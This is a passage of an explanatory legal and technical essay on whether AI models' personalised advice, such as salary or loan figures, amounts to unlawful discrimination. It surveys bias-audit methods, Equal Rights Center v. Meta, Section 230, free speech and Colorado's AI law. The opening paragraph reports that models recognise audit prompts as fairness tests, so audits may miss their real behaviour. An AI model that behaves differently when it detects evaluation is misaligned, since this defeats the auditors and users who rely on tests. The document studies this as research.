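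An audit that is obviously a test may not reveal a model's preferences. When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models declared a tie every time. They also declared a tie whenever only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. But when the researchers asked what the request was for, the models described 89 percent of the racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2 percent of the sets that disguised the comparison by varying the applicants' qualifications. A company that relied on otherwise identical applications would learn little about how its model ranks real applicants.

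### From test prompts to real users

Large audits need a stricter threshold for statistical significance, which can change their conclusions. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias in résumé screening, so their threshold fell from 0.05 to about 0.0036. Two results that would have met the usual threshold were no longer significant: Grok 4.1 Fast's, with a p-value of 0.019, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's, with a p-value of 0.041.

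Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes small real gaps harder to detect, so a gap may exist even if no result is significant after correction. A claimant can avoid this problem by choosing one comparison before seeing any data, but not by trying dozens of names and reporting the worst result.

One-word answers are easy to count, but few users ask for them. If Anna asks whether her employer broke the law, a bare "no" leaves out advice to consult a lawyer or check her state's rules. An audit limited to such answers will miss differences in quality and tone. The format may also change the bias. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) compared models' explicit choices of gender with the characters in scripts they wrote freely. The choices reflected patterns in each country, while the scripts in local languages skewed male. The one-word format probably does not explain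 Tonneau and colleagues' main result, since they cite other work that found the same dependence on cues in open-ended answers.

Random variation causes a different problem for audits that count how often an answer changes. Suppose a model says "yes" to Anna with probability p and to Daniel with probability q. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that the expected share of pairs with different answers is:

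expected share = average noise floor + (p − q)²

The noise floor is the share of answer pairs that differ when the prompt stays the same. If Anna's chance of hearing "yes" (p) is 50 percent and the other user's (q) is 60 percent, the average noise floor is 49 percent, and the bias raises the share of pairs that differ by only 1 percentage point. An auditor who counted changed answers would see almost no sign of the 10-point gap between the two users.

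The direction of the changes is more revealing. In 100 pairs, only Daniel would get a "yes" about 30 times, and only Anna about 20 times. An auditor can detect that imbalance with enough pairs, but Anna sees only one answer and can't tell bias from bad luck. Setting the model to its least random mode does not always make its answers consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one model running on a provider's servers still gave inconsistent answers in that mode.

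Audits also go out of date. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants with the same résumé. Each of the 13 models from 2024 onward showed either no significant gap or a gap in favor of Black applicants, of up to 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the later GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The evidence for a reversal includes only one older model, but the newer models differ enough that a result for one can't be assumed to hold for its successor. A user who complains about advice from last year needs evidence about the version that gave it.

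Even a current audit may not test the product people use. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's developer interface, and warn that ChatGPT's own instructions and filters could produce different answers.

### Bias tests and legal tests

Zollo and colleagues argue that common bias tests do not match the aims of anti-discrimination law and regulation. The tests often score a system's text rather than the decisions that follow from it, so a system can pass and still contribute to unequal decisions.

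They demonstrated this with 250 invented résumés for a social worker's job. Each résumé appeared under White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names, and five small models summarized it for a hiring manager. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a text overlaps with a reference summary. Llama-2-7B had the best average score, and no model's scores differed by more than 0.02 between groups. Based on these scores, an employer might choose Llama-2-7B and say that no less discriminatory alternative was available.

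But when another language model played the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose White candidates for interview at a rate about 5 percent higher than Black or Hispanic candidates. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2 percent. Most of the bias seems to have come from the summaries, because the gap shrank considerably when Llama-2-7B wrote them without seeing the names. The researchers then compared the summaries on features that matter for the job, such as whether they mentioned emotional intelligence, and Gemma-2-2B's were fairer on every feature. An employer who had measured those features could have found the better alternative.

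Zollo and colleagues' other experiments show how easily a test's conclusion can change. In one, they used seven models to write hostile questions about women and counted how often four chatbots gave toxic replies. Llama3-8B looked the worst overall, but it looked the best when Mistral-7B wrote the questions. In another, Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than Gemma-2-2B on single questions but more biased when the same questions came after a conversation. In a third, a setting that users can adjust made an image generator sexualize Latina women far more than other women. A company could, deliberately or not, pick the test conditions that make its product look fair, which the researchers call "d-hacking".

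The résumé experiment is the strongest support for the legal argument, although it used a model in place of a human hiring manager. The other experiments measured toxic replies and sexualized images, not decisions about jobs, loans or homes. They show that bias tests are unreliable, but not that an unreliable test hid a violation of one of the statutes.

### Pattern, cause and harm in court

Audits are best at showing patterns. If a claimant tests the right version of the system with realistic questions and several cues, and Anna's figure is consistently lower than Daniel's, a court would have good evidence of how the system behaves. A provider could respond with an audit that found no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran caution against treating their own null result as proof of fairness, since there could still be smaller gaps, or bias in response to different cues. A court would need to know the smallest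 gap the provider's audit could have detected, and whether the model could distinguish the test from ordinary use.

Cause is harder to prove. A well-run audit changes only the cue, so it shows that the cue changed the answer, but not which feature of the cue did. A first name can suggest social class as well as race. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) add in *Compared to What?* that a model may react to almost any change in wording. On 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9 percent of the time, and rephrasing a sentence changed it 14.1 percent. They also reanalyzed a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when they used rephrasing as the baseline, and none of those involved gender.

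Some effects do exceed the background variation. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.41 percent of its judgments after counterfactual changes such as swapped identities, against a baseline of 1.33 percent. Yang and colleagues also found that changing a biography's gender to female made two models lean slightly from "professor" toward "nurse". The shift rarely changed the final answer, but it was consistent. This matters for a discrimination claim because a small shift that always goes against women puts them at a disadvantage in a way that random changes from rephrasing do not.

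A flawed design can also create a pattern that has nothing to do with race, and an opposing expert would look for this kind of error first. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black-associated names seemed to lower an application's score by 0.32 points. But the experiment had paired those names with weaker applications more often. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01 points.

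Harm to a particular plaintiff is the hardest to prove. Suppose an assistant tells 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women with the same facts that they qualify for a benefit. Of 100 women, 50 are told they don't qualify. If the assistant had treated all 100 women as men, that number would have been about 40, so sex accounts for about 10 of the 50 refusals. Based on these figures alone, the estimated chance that sex made the difference for any one of the 50 is only about 20 percent, well below the "more likely than not" standard usual in civil cases. A claim about the system as a whole is easier to support because it doesn't require identifying which women were refused due to their sex.

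The plaintiff would also need to show how the answer affected her, since she might have ignored it and applied anyway. She would need the conversation, the stored memory and the model version to reconstruct what happened, and the provider holds most of those records.

### Unstable group effects and real disadvantage

A provider could cite Tonneau and colleagues' findings in its defense, arguing that the model does not discriminate by race because the gap between Black and White users changes direction with the cue. But each user is affected by the cues she actually gives. If an assistant recommends less to a woman because her name is Lakisha, it doesn't help her that the gap is reversed for users who state their race. Her claim would concern the effect of the name, and she would not need to prove that the model treats all Black users alike.

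OLMo 2 never guessed from a question in AAVE that the user was Black, but it recommended salaries about 8 percent lower for those questions than for the same questions in standard English. This is weak evidence that the model recommended less because it inferred the user's race. The result fits disparate impact better, because the model may have responded to the wording itself, and the lower recommendations would fall mainly on Black users.

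The harm to Black users as a group would depend on how many people write to assistants in AAVE. Suppose that 20 percent of Black users and 1 percent of White users do, and that the usual recommendation is $100,000. The assistant would tell each user who writes in AAVE to ask for $8,000 less. The average recommendation for Black users would be only $1,520 lower than for White users, and an audit that used names would not detect that gap.

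These shares are invented, and a claimant would need real ones. Tonneau and colleagues point out that many Black Americans don't speak AAVE and that some of its speakers aren't Black. Their AAVE questions were also machine translations, although a native speaker checked them. But a provider would find the lower figure hard to justify. The questions already stated the job, location, education and experience, and the dialect added nothing that should affect pay.

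## Which laws apply to a conversation with an assistant, and who is answerable?

Even if a provider can't justify giving some users a lower salary figure, doing so is unlawful only if a statute covers the conversation. Whether one does depends largely on who runs the assistant.

Suppose Anna, from the salary example, wants to borrow $20,000 and asks her bank's assistant which loan would suit her. If the assistant recommends a more expensive loan because she is a woman, the bank may be liable under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, just as it might be for a loan officer's advice. The bank would struggle to avoid liability by blaming the software. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a consumer case about a refund, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

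Anna could get an identical recommendation from a general-purpose assistant. Its provider isn't lending her anything, so the credit statute probably doesn't apply unless the provider counts as a creditor. Employment law can sometimes apply to companies other than the employer. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court let job applicants sue a software supplier as an agent of the employers that used its software. If no such law applies to the provider, Anna needs one that covers consumer services in general.

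### Federal civil rights law

Anna can't rely on Title II of the Civil Rights Act because it doesn't cover sex. It does cover religion, but a Muslim user would still have to show that the assistant counts as a place of public accommodation, and the statute covers only the types of place it lists. A federal court in Virginia rejected a similar attempt in Noah v. AOL Time Warner (2003), holding that online chat rooms were not a place of public accommodation under Title II. The statute provides for court orders but not damages, so a user who won would get no compensation for bad advice.

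Section 1981 bars racial discrimination in contracts, and since Congress amended it in 1991, it has covered a contract's benefits and terms as well as its formation. A paying subscriber has a contract with the provider, and a free user who accepted the terms of service could argue that she has one too, because she provides her data in return. If a Black user gets worse answers than a white user, she could claim that she receives less under the same contract. But *The Customer Caste* notes that most courts have been unsympathetic to such claims.

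Section 1981 also requires proof of intentional discrimination. Since Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media (2020), the plaintiff must show that the business would have treated her better if she had not been Black. A counterfactual audit is well suited to testing this, but it doesn't establish intent. A Section 1981 claim over OLMo 2's dialect gap would probably fail without evidence that the model inferred users' race.

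### State public accommodation and consumer protection laws

State and local laws are more likely to apply. The D.C. Human Rights Act defines a place of public accommodation as any person or place that gives people in the District access to a service or good, whether or not it charges or has a physical location there. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), in a case against Meta, quotes this definition. It appears broad enough to cover a free chatbot. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments of every kind, and in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) a state appeals court let a user challenge the distribution of insurance ads under the act. Other states have narrower laws, and some courts have tied them to physical places.

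Unlike Congress, the EU has passed general bans on race and sex discrimination in access to goods and services offered to the public. But the directive on sex discrimination excludes the content of media and advertising, and a provider might argue that a chatbot's answer is media content. EU-wide rules on age and religion mostly concern employment.

Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices without depending on a list of traits, so a claim can rest on what a company told its customers. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes two 1968 decisions in which the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, found that landlords had deceived the public by failing to disclose that they would not rent to Black tenants. State consumer laws routinely use the same language as the federal statute.

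By this reasoning, a provider that advertised advice suited to each individual could deceive Anna if its assistant lowered her figure because of her sex. The provider might avoid the deception claim by warning users about the gap, but the practice could still be unfair.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's answers discriminated between its users. In the closest case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in February 2025 over college ads on Facebook and Instagram.

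The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately shows for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users. It alleges steering, which means directing people toward or away from options because of a protected characteristic. According to the complaint, for-profit colleges often provide a worse education at a higher price, and their students are less likely to graduate.

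Meta delivers ads in two stages. First, Meta and the advertiser choose a target audience. Then Meta's algorithm selects who in that audience sees the ad, based partly on the ad's predicted relevance to each user. The complaint concerns only the second stage.

The main evidence is a 2024 study in which academic researchers bought pairs of ads, one for a for-profit college and one for a public college, and ran both at the same time for the same audience. A gap between the two therefore couldn't come from the advertiser's choice of audience or from who was online. The researchers ran three experiments with six pairs each, and the table shows one statistically significant pair from each.

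| Experiment | Black share of audience, for-profit college ad | Black share of audience, public college ad | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text and images | 54.00% | 46.61% | 5 of 6 |
| Real ads the colleges had used | 54.56% | 42.35% | 6 of 6 |
| Real ads, for-profit colleges that had faced legal scrutiny | 52.56% | 44.26% | 4 of 6 |

Both kinds of ad reached many users of both races, so the claim is about proportions and not about total exclusion.

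Both counts of the suit come under the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act, not any federal civil rights statute. The first count also relies on the D.C. Human Rights Act, because a violation of that act in dealings between a merchant and a consumer can also violate the consumer statute. It alleges that Meta denied Black users full and equal enjoyment of its service, both by using race or proxies for race and through a neutral practice with a disparate impact. The second count alleges that Meta deceived users by telling them it chose ads for their relevance and value when it was partly choosing them by race.

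On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams refused to dismiss either count, holding that the alleged conduct, if proved, could violate both D.C. statutes. She called the public accommodation claim "archetypal". She did not find that Meta had discriminated, because at that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. Meta argued that she should instead apply a narrower rule against ads indicating that a business will refuse some people. She disagreed because the Equal Rights Center had not accused Meta of publishing such ads.

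The judge required the plaintiff to support the disparate impact claim by identifying a specific practice and connecting it to a disparity. She accepted Meta's ad delivery algorithm as the practice. She did not decide whether Meta could justify the disparity, which could be central later in the case.

Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the suit, reads the order as approving claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The order gives less support to the disparate treatment claim. The judge accepted the allegation that Meta had acted because of users' race, but she discussed only disparate impact when she answered Meta's argument about intent.

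The case was still pending when Brody wrote in November 2025, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page lists it as ongoing. There is no report of a ruling on the merits.

### From advertisements to answers

The order matters for chatbots because the court accepted that a free service open to everyone may still deny equal service by showing people different content. According to the complaint, users give Meta their data in exchange for personalized ads. The argument is easier to make about an assistant, because Meta could say that its ads are a product for advertisers, whereas answers are what chatbot users come for. The Human Rights Act also covers perceived race, so it could apply to an assistant that guessed a user's race from a name, even if the guess was wrong.

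Other parts of the case would be harder to repeat. The researchers could count how often two known kinds of ad reached each group. Chatbot answers vary much more, and the direction of a gap can depend on the cue. A claimant would also have to name the practice responsible. "The model" might be too vague, although the judge did accept Meta's algorithm as a practice. A claimant could more specifically challenge the provider's decision to give the model a user's account name. An obvious less discriminatory alternative is to leave the name out when the question doesn't require it.

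Providers are likely to argue, as Meta does about ads, that tailoring makes the service more relevant. Brody's reply draws on Henderson v. United States, a 1950 case about racial segregation on trains. The Supreme Court held that limited demand from Black passengers could not justify refusing service to an individual. Similarly, a provider couldn't defend Anna's lower figure by showing that women on average ask for less. But Henderson applied a statute on interstate transport, so it is only an analogy. The Meta order is a trial court's reading of D.C. law, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

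### Section 230 and text the system writes itself

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Meta invoked it because other organizations had supplied the college ads. Judge Williams rejected the defense at that stage because the alleged harm came from Meta's steering, not the ads' content.

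Other courts have disagreed about similar claims. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings from March 2026. In Suddeth v. Meta, the court accepted the Section 230 defense because the plaintiffs had focused on algorithmic amplification. In Bouck v. Meta, the court rejected it because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write the ads. The Bouck plaintiffs still lost in June, when the court held that federal securities law barred their claims.

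A chatbot provider's position is closer to Meta's in Bouck, since its system writes the answer. Baughman (2026) argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that Section 230 doesn't protect such systems. Her law firm represents Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who sued Google after its Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let his defamation claims proceed (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and the judge declined to dismiss that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence.

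Baran, Kim and Halberstadter defend immunity for generative tools. They argue that the output depends on what the user enters, and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. This argument is stronger when an advertiser prompts a tool to write a fraudulent ad than in Anna's case, where the model supplied the figure of $118,000 in answer to her question. If a different first name produces a different figure, the tool isn't working the same way for everyone.

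Section 230 may still protect an assistant that passes on other people's material, such as job postings. If an assistant showed women and men different postings, the claim would resemble the one against Meta, and the result could depend on whether the court followed Judge Williams or Suddeth.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), says that chatbots that use a person's data to give advice may fall outside the protection, but that courts have not settled the question. Congress hasn't settled it either. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz's objection blocked a bill to deny AI companies immunity for content their systems generate.

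### Free speech

Providers can also argue that an assistant's answers are speech and that anti-discrimination law can't dictate their content. In April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block a Colorado law that required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The company called developing a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

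The Supreme Court strengthened this kind of argument considerably in 303 Creative v. Elenis (2023), which held that Colorado could not use its public accommodation law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. But the designer was willing to serve gay customers on other projects and objected only to the message. If an assistant recommends $124,000 to Daniel and withholds that figure from Anna only because of her sex, the provider has no objection to the message itself. An equal treatment rule would leave the provider free to recommend any salary, as long as the user's sex didn't change it. If the provider didn't know about the gap, it would also be hard to describe the gap as an opinion the provider wanted to express.

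Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations (1973) supports this reply. The Supreme Court allowed a city to stop a newspaper from listing job ads in separate columns for men and women, holding that the newspaper's choice of layout did not give it a constitutional right to help employers discriminate.

Courts have said little about whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she wrote that the companies had failed to explain why a language model's words are speech. Other providers can still argue that they are, with a better explanation.

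### Injury and proof

In federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury even if the defendant broke a statute, as the Supreme Court held in TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021). If Anna followed the advice and the employer would have paid more, she can show a financial loss. If she ignored it, she would have to argue that unequal treatment is itself an injury. The Court accepted that argument in Heckler v. Mathews (1984), when it let a man challenge unequal Social Security rules even though winning might bring him no extra money. That case concerned a government program, so a court might not extend it to a single chatbot answer.

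Federal courts have allowed at least one suit over how Meta distributes ads to proceed. Law360's *Rosemarie Vargas, et al v. Facebook, Inc* page records that in 2023 an appeals court revived a proposed class action over housing ads, and that in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal.

The D.C. consumer statute is easier to use. It lets a public interest organization sue on behalf of consumers, and deceptive practices can violate it even if nobody was misled. The Equal Rights Center alleged that Black users lost information about public colleges and that the steering stigmatized them as less able students. Judge Williams held that the Center could sue on behalf of Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District without naming an individual who had chosen a worse college.

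Providers may also rely on warnings that their assistants make mistakes. In 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable person would take its output as fact, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Such a warning might weaken Anna's claim that she relied on the advice, but it would not explain why Daniel got a higher figure.

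Finding the facts for a complaint may be a bigger obstacle. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, explain that a disparate treatment claim needs a comparator, meaning someone similar outside the protected group who was treated better. A disparate impact claim needs data on outcomes for each group. The plaintiff also needs specific facts before she can obtain the defendant's records through the court. Mukherjee and Chang are concerned with AI agents that shop anonymously, which would leave retailers with no record of who their customers were. An assistant's provider may well have such records, but Anna can see only her own. The Equal Rights Center used the researchers' experiment to supply the missing facts, and a counterfactual audit could do the same for a chatbot.

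### When developer and deployer are different companies

A business that offers career advice may build its assistant on another company's model. If the business adds each customer's sex to the instructions and the advice changes as a result, the business is largely at fault. If its instructions are neutral but the model recommends less to users with women's names, both companies contributed, because the developer built the model and the business chose it, perhaps without testing it.

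The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets rules for how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in suits under existing discrimination law. Signed in May, it replaces the law that xAI challenged and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives individuals no new right to sue. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended and the system materially contributed to the violation. A company also can't use a contract to shift liability that arises solely from its own actions, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

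These rules may not apply for some time, because a court order in the xAI case also suspends enforcement of the new law until 14 days after the judge rules on the company's request for a preliminary injunction, according to LawFuel. The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, arguing that the original law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. The new law removes many of the disputed provisions, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

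Even if it were in force, the law would do little for users of general-purpose assistants. It covers technology that materially influences a decision about a person in fields such as employment, housing and lending. When Anna asks what salary to request, nobody is using the answer to make a decision about her. The law also exempts tools that answer questions in ordinary language if no one markets or intends them for such decisions and a use policy prohibits that use. The exemption doesn't stop her from suing under other laws. With a product such as ChatGPT, she wouldn't need to divide the blame between two companies, because OpenAI both develops the model and offers the assistant to the public.

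## When is a tailored answer disparate treatment?

A tailored answer is disparate treatment when a business covered by the law intentionally gives a user worse advice because of a protected characteristic. A written instruction to suggest lower salaries to Black users would easily fit this definition. Most of the gaps that researchers have measured in AI models' advice are harder to classify, because nobody at the company appears to have chosen them.

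### The elements of a claim

The claimant first needs a relationship that a statute covers, and whether a statute applies depends mostly on who runs the assistant. Suppose Anna and Daniel get their salary advice from a staffing agency's assistant while the agency is trying to place them in jobs. Title VII forbids employment agencies to discriminate, so assume it covers the advice.

The claimant must also have received worse treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment case, the U.S. Supreme Court took "discriminate against" to mean treating a person worse than others who are similarly situated. If Anna and Daniel have the same qualifications, a suggestion of $118,000 instead of $124,000 is worse treatment. A less friendly greeting probably isn't. The harm doesn't have to be large, at least in claims against employers. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the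 Court held that a police sergeant could challenge a transfer without showing that it had harmed her significantly.

Title VII protects individuals, so a business can't offset bad treatment of one woman with good treatment of another. Bostock gives the example of an employer who fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer has discriminated twice, even though he treats men and women about equally as groups. The agency therefore couldn't defend Anna's lower figure by showing that its assistant recommends more to female nurses than to male ones, or that the gaps average out to zero. Daniel could also sue if the assistant recommended less to him because he is a man. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof. Such claims are plausible,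 since some audits have found gaps in favor of women or Black users.

Finally, the protected characteristic must have caused the worse treatment. The usual test is but-for causation, which the Supreme Court said means to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A counterfactual audit follows almost the same procedure. Sex doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one. Anna's figure also depends on her degree, her experience and the city, but the agency can't avoid liability by pointing to those factors if a man with the same record would have got a higher figure.

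The same is true when sex matters only in combination with something else. In Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971), a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. It argued that its reason was motherhood and that it generally favored women in hiring, but it lost on both points. An assistant that lowered its figure only for women who mentioned their children would be in a similar position.

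Section 1981 has a stricter causation rule than Title VII. In the Comcast case, a Black-owned television company said Comcast had refused to carry its channels because of race, while Comcast cited low demand and limited bandwidth. An appeals court let the suit proceed on the theory that race had played "some role". The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege in the complaint, and prove at trial, that the harm would not have occurred but for race (opinion on FindLaw).

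Since 1991, Title VII claimants have had an easier way to win, which is to show that sex or race was a motivating factor, even if it didn't change the result. A defendant who proves that the result would have been the same avoids damages but can still face a court order.

This difference could decide a case about an assistant, because its answers vary at random. In the earlier benefits example, sex accounted for only about 10 of the 50 refusals, so an individual woman could not easily show that her sex caused her refusal. Under the motivating-factor test, she could argue that the model gave weight to her sex in every answer, including those that would have been the same otherwise. A Black user with the same evidence would probably lose under Section 1981. Cases about salary figures are easier to litigate, because a name that lowers the whole range affects nearly everyone who has it.

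### Why a true average is no defense

The agency might say that the lower figure is realistic because women in the field receive lower offers. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978), even though the statistics behind it were correct.

The department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees, and it paid men and women the same monthly pension. Women live longer on average, so a woman's pension cost more. The department therefore deducted 14.84 percent more for pension contributions from women's pay than from men's. Nobody disputed the life expectancy figures or accused the department of hostility toward women.

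The Court still found discrimination. It held that "even a true generalization about the class" can't justify disqualifying a person whom the generalization doesn't fit. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man, and they would get nothing in return for the pay they had lost because of their sex. The Court also refused to create an exception for cost, since Title VII doesn't contain one. It noted that the averages could be misleading, because part of the gap in life expectancy might exist only because men smoked more.

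Suppose women with Anna's qualifications receive offers of $118,000 on average and equally qualified men receive $124,000. Anna may be one of the many women who could get $130,000, and an assistant that assigns her the women's average treats her in the way Manhart forbids. The agency's position is worse in one respect than that of the department in Manhart, because the pay gap may come from discrimination by employers.

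Under the ruling, an assistant could still tell both Anna and Daniel that women in this job receive lower offers on average, which might help Anna negotiate. The legal problem begins when the assistant uses that average to choose a lower target for her.

### Five versions of the salary answer

A claim's strength depends mainly on how directly the evidence links the lower figure to the protected characteristic and on whether anyone chose to make the figure depend on it.

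| What lowers the figure | Proof of cause | Proof of intent | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's instruction to vary by race | The instruction, plus evidence that the model followed it | The instruction | Very strong |
| A memory note that states the user's sex | Repeated tests with the note changed | Disputed | Fairly strong |
| The user's first name | Tests with many names for each sex | Disputed | Moderate |
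| The user's dialect | Usually missing | Usually missing | Weak |
| The user's own request | Points to the request, not the user's sex | Points to the user's choice | Weak in most cases |

**An instruction to vary by race.** Suppose the agency's hidden instructions tell the model to suggest 5 percent less to Black candidates. A claimant who has those instructions hardly needs an audit, except to confirm that they changed the model's answers. The agency's reasons, such as that candidates who ask for less get hired faster, don't help it. The Supreme Court compared this kind of excuse to burning down a neighbor's house to improve the view, which is still arson. An instruction to use "the typical salary for the user's demographic" sounds more neutral but has the same defect. The main difficulty is finding the instruction, and a claimant might need an audit to get far enough in court to demand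 the agency's records.

**A stated trait in memory.** Suppose Anna mentioned months ago that she is a woman, the assistant saved the fact, and it now recommends a lower figure as a result. An expert can test causation relatively easily by changing that one word in the note, running the question many times and comparing the averages. The agency can't plausibly argue that the model was reacting to something else, though it can argue that no employee wanted the gap. Anna can reply that the agency chose to give the model the note for a question to which her sex was irrelevant. Her claim would be weaker if the note also said that she was returning after ten years away from work, because the model might have lowered the figure for that reason.

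**A name** is less direct evidence because it carries other information, such as age and social class. A single pair of names can also mislead, as Greg Baker's did in the pain study. Anna would need to test many names, chosen so that the women's and men's names are otherwise similar. If the figures are consistently lower for the women's names, the agency could still argue that the model responds to strings of letters and has no concept of sex. That argument becomes less convincing with each additional name, because what these names have in common is that they usually belong to women. A man named Ashley who received the lower figure would have a further problem, since federal courts have disagreed about whether Title VII covers discrimination based on a mistaken belief about someone's group.

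A disparate treatment claim based on dialect is weaker still. OLMo 2 recommended lower figures for questions in African American Vernacular English, but it never guessed from them that the user was Black. A white user who wrote the same words would presumably have received the same low figure. If so, race was not a but-for cause of the figure any individual user received.

A claimant could object that this comparison is unfair because it holds constant a trait closely tied to race. The employers in Bostock proposed a similar comparison, between a gay man and a lesbian, whom they would also have fired, and the Court rejected it. But the Court's reasoning doesn't extend easily to dialect. It pointed out that nobody can explain who counts as homosexual without using the concept of sex, whereas one can describe a dialect's grammar without mentioning race. The claimant would therefore still need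 separate evidence that the model had linked the dialect to race.

Anna might write, "I'm a woman. What do women usually get in this job?" An assistant that replies with $118,000 has answered her question. To test whether her sex also affected the figure, Daniel can ask what women usually get. If he is also told $118,000, the figure came from the request rather than the user's sex.

The claim gets stronger if the assistant does more than Anna asked. A user who wants advice on negotiating as a woman has not asked for a lower target, let alone one in every later conversation. The agency couldn't rely on a waiver in its terms of service either, because the Supreme Court said in Alexander v. Gardner-Denver (1974) that employees can't waive their Title VII rights in advance.

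### Whose intent counts when nobody chose the difference?

Disparate treatment must be intentional, but it doesn't require a wish to harm anyone. The department in Manhart had no such wish, yet it broke the law because it deliberately used sex to set contributions. Good faith affected only the remedy. The Court refused to order refunds for past years, partly because careful and well-meaning pension managers could have believed that such plans were legal.

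Intent is harder to establish with a language model because there may have been no decision to use the user's sex. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) argues that the intent standard becomes "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems, because it is very difficult to infer what a developer or deployer intended from a system that even experts struggle to explain. The paper also cites the view that machines can't have intent, since intent is something we attribute to people.

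Discriminatory intent might come from the people whose bias a system learned. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a British medical school that used software in the 1980s to select applicants. The software had learned from decisions by the school's staff, who had been biased against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, and it repeated their bias. Those staff worked for the institution that was responsible. A language model, however, learns from text by millions of strangers, and it would be odd to hold a staffing agency that uses one liable for their intentions.

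Anna's best argument is probably that the agency shouldn't escape liability by replacing a human adviser with software that behaves the same way. If an employee of the agency had recommended less to her because she was a woman, the agency could be liable even if its managers had forbidden it. The software's lack of conscious prejudice would not matter much, because a federal appeals court held in Thomas v. Eastman Kodak (1999) that disparate treatment includes decisions based on unthinking stereotypes.

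She could also quote Bostock, in which the majority equated intentionally relying on an employee's sex with making a choice that would have been different had the employee's sex been different. Read literally, that means a well-run audit would prove intent. But the employers in that case admitted, for purposes of the appeal, that they had fired the workers for being gay or transgender, so the Court had no reason to consider a difference that nobody had chosen. It also repeated that disparate treatment must be intentional. The agency would reply that an adviser with unconscious stereotypes still makes a decision about Anna, but that nobody at the agency made one.

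Both readings are defensible. The comparison with a human adviser is more persuasive when the model responds to a stated trait or a name than when it responds to dialect, because its behavior more closely resembles the conduct the statute was meant to stop. But a court that requires a human decision would have to look for one elsewhere, such as in how the company responded when it learned about the gap.

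### Does it become intentional after an audit?

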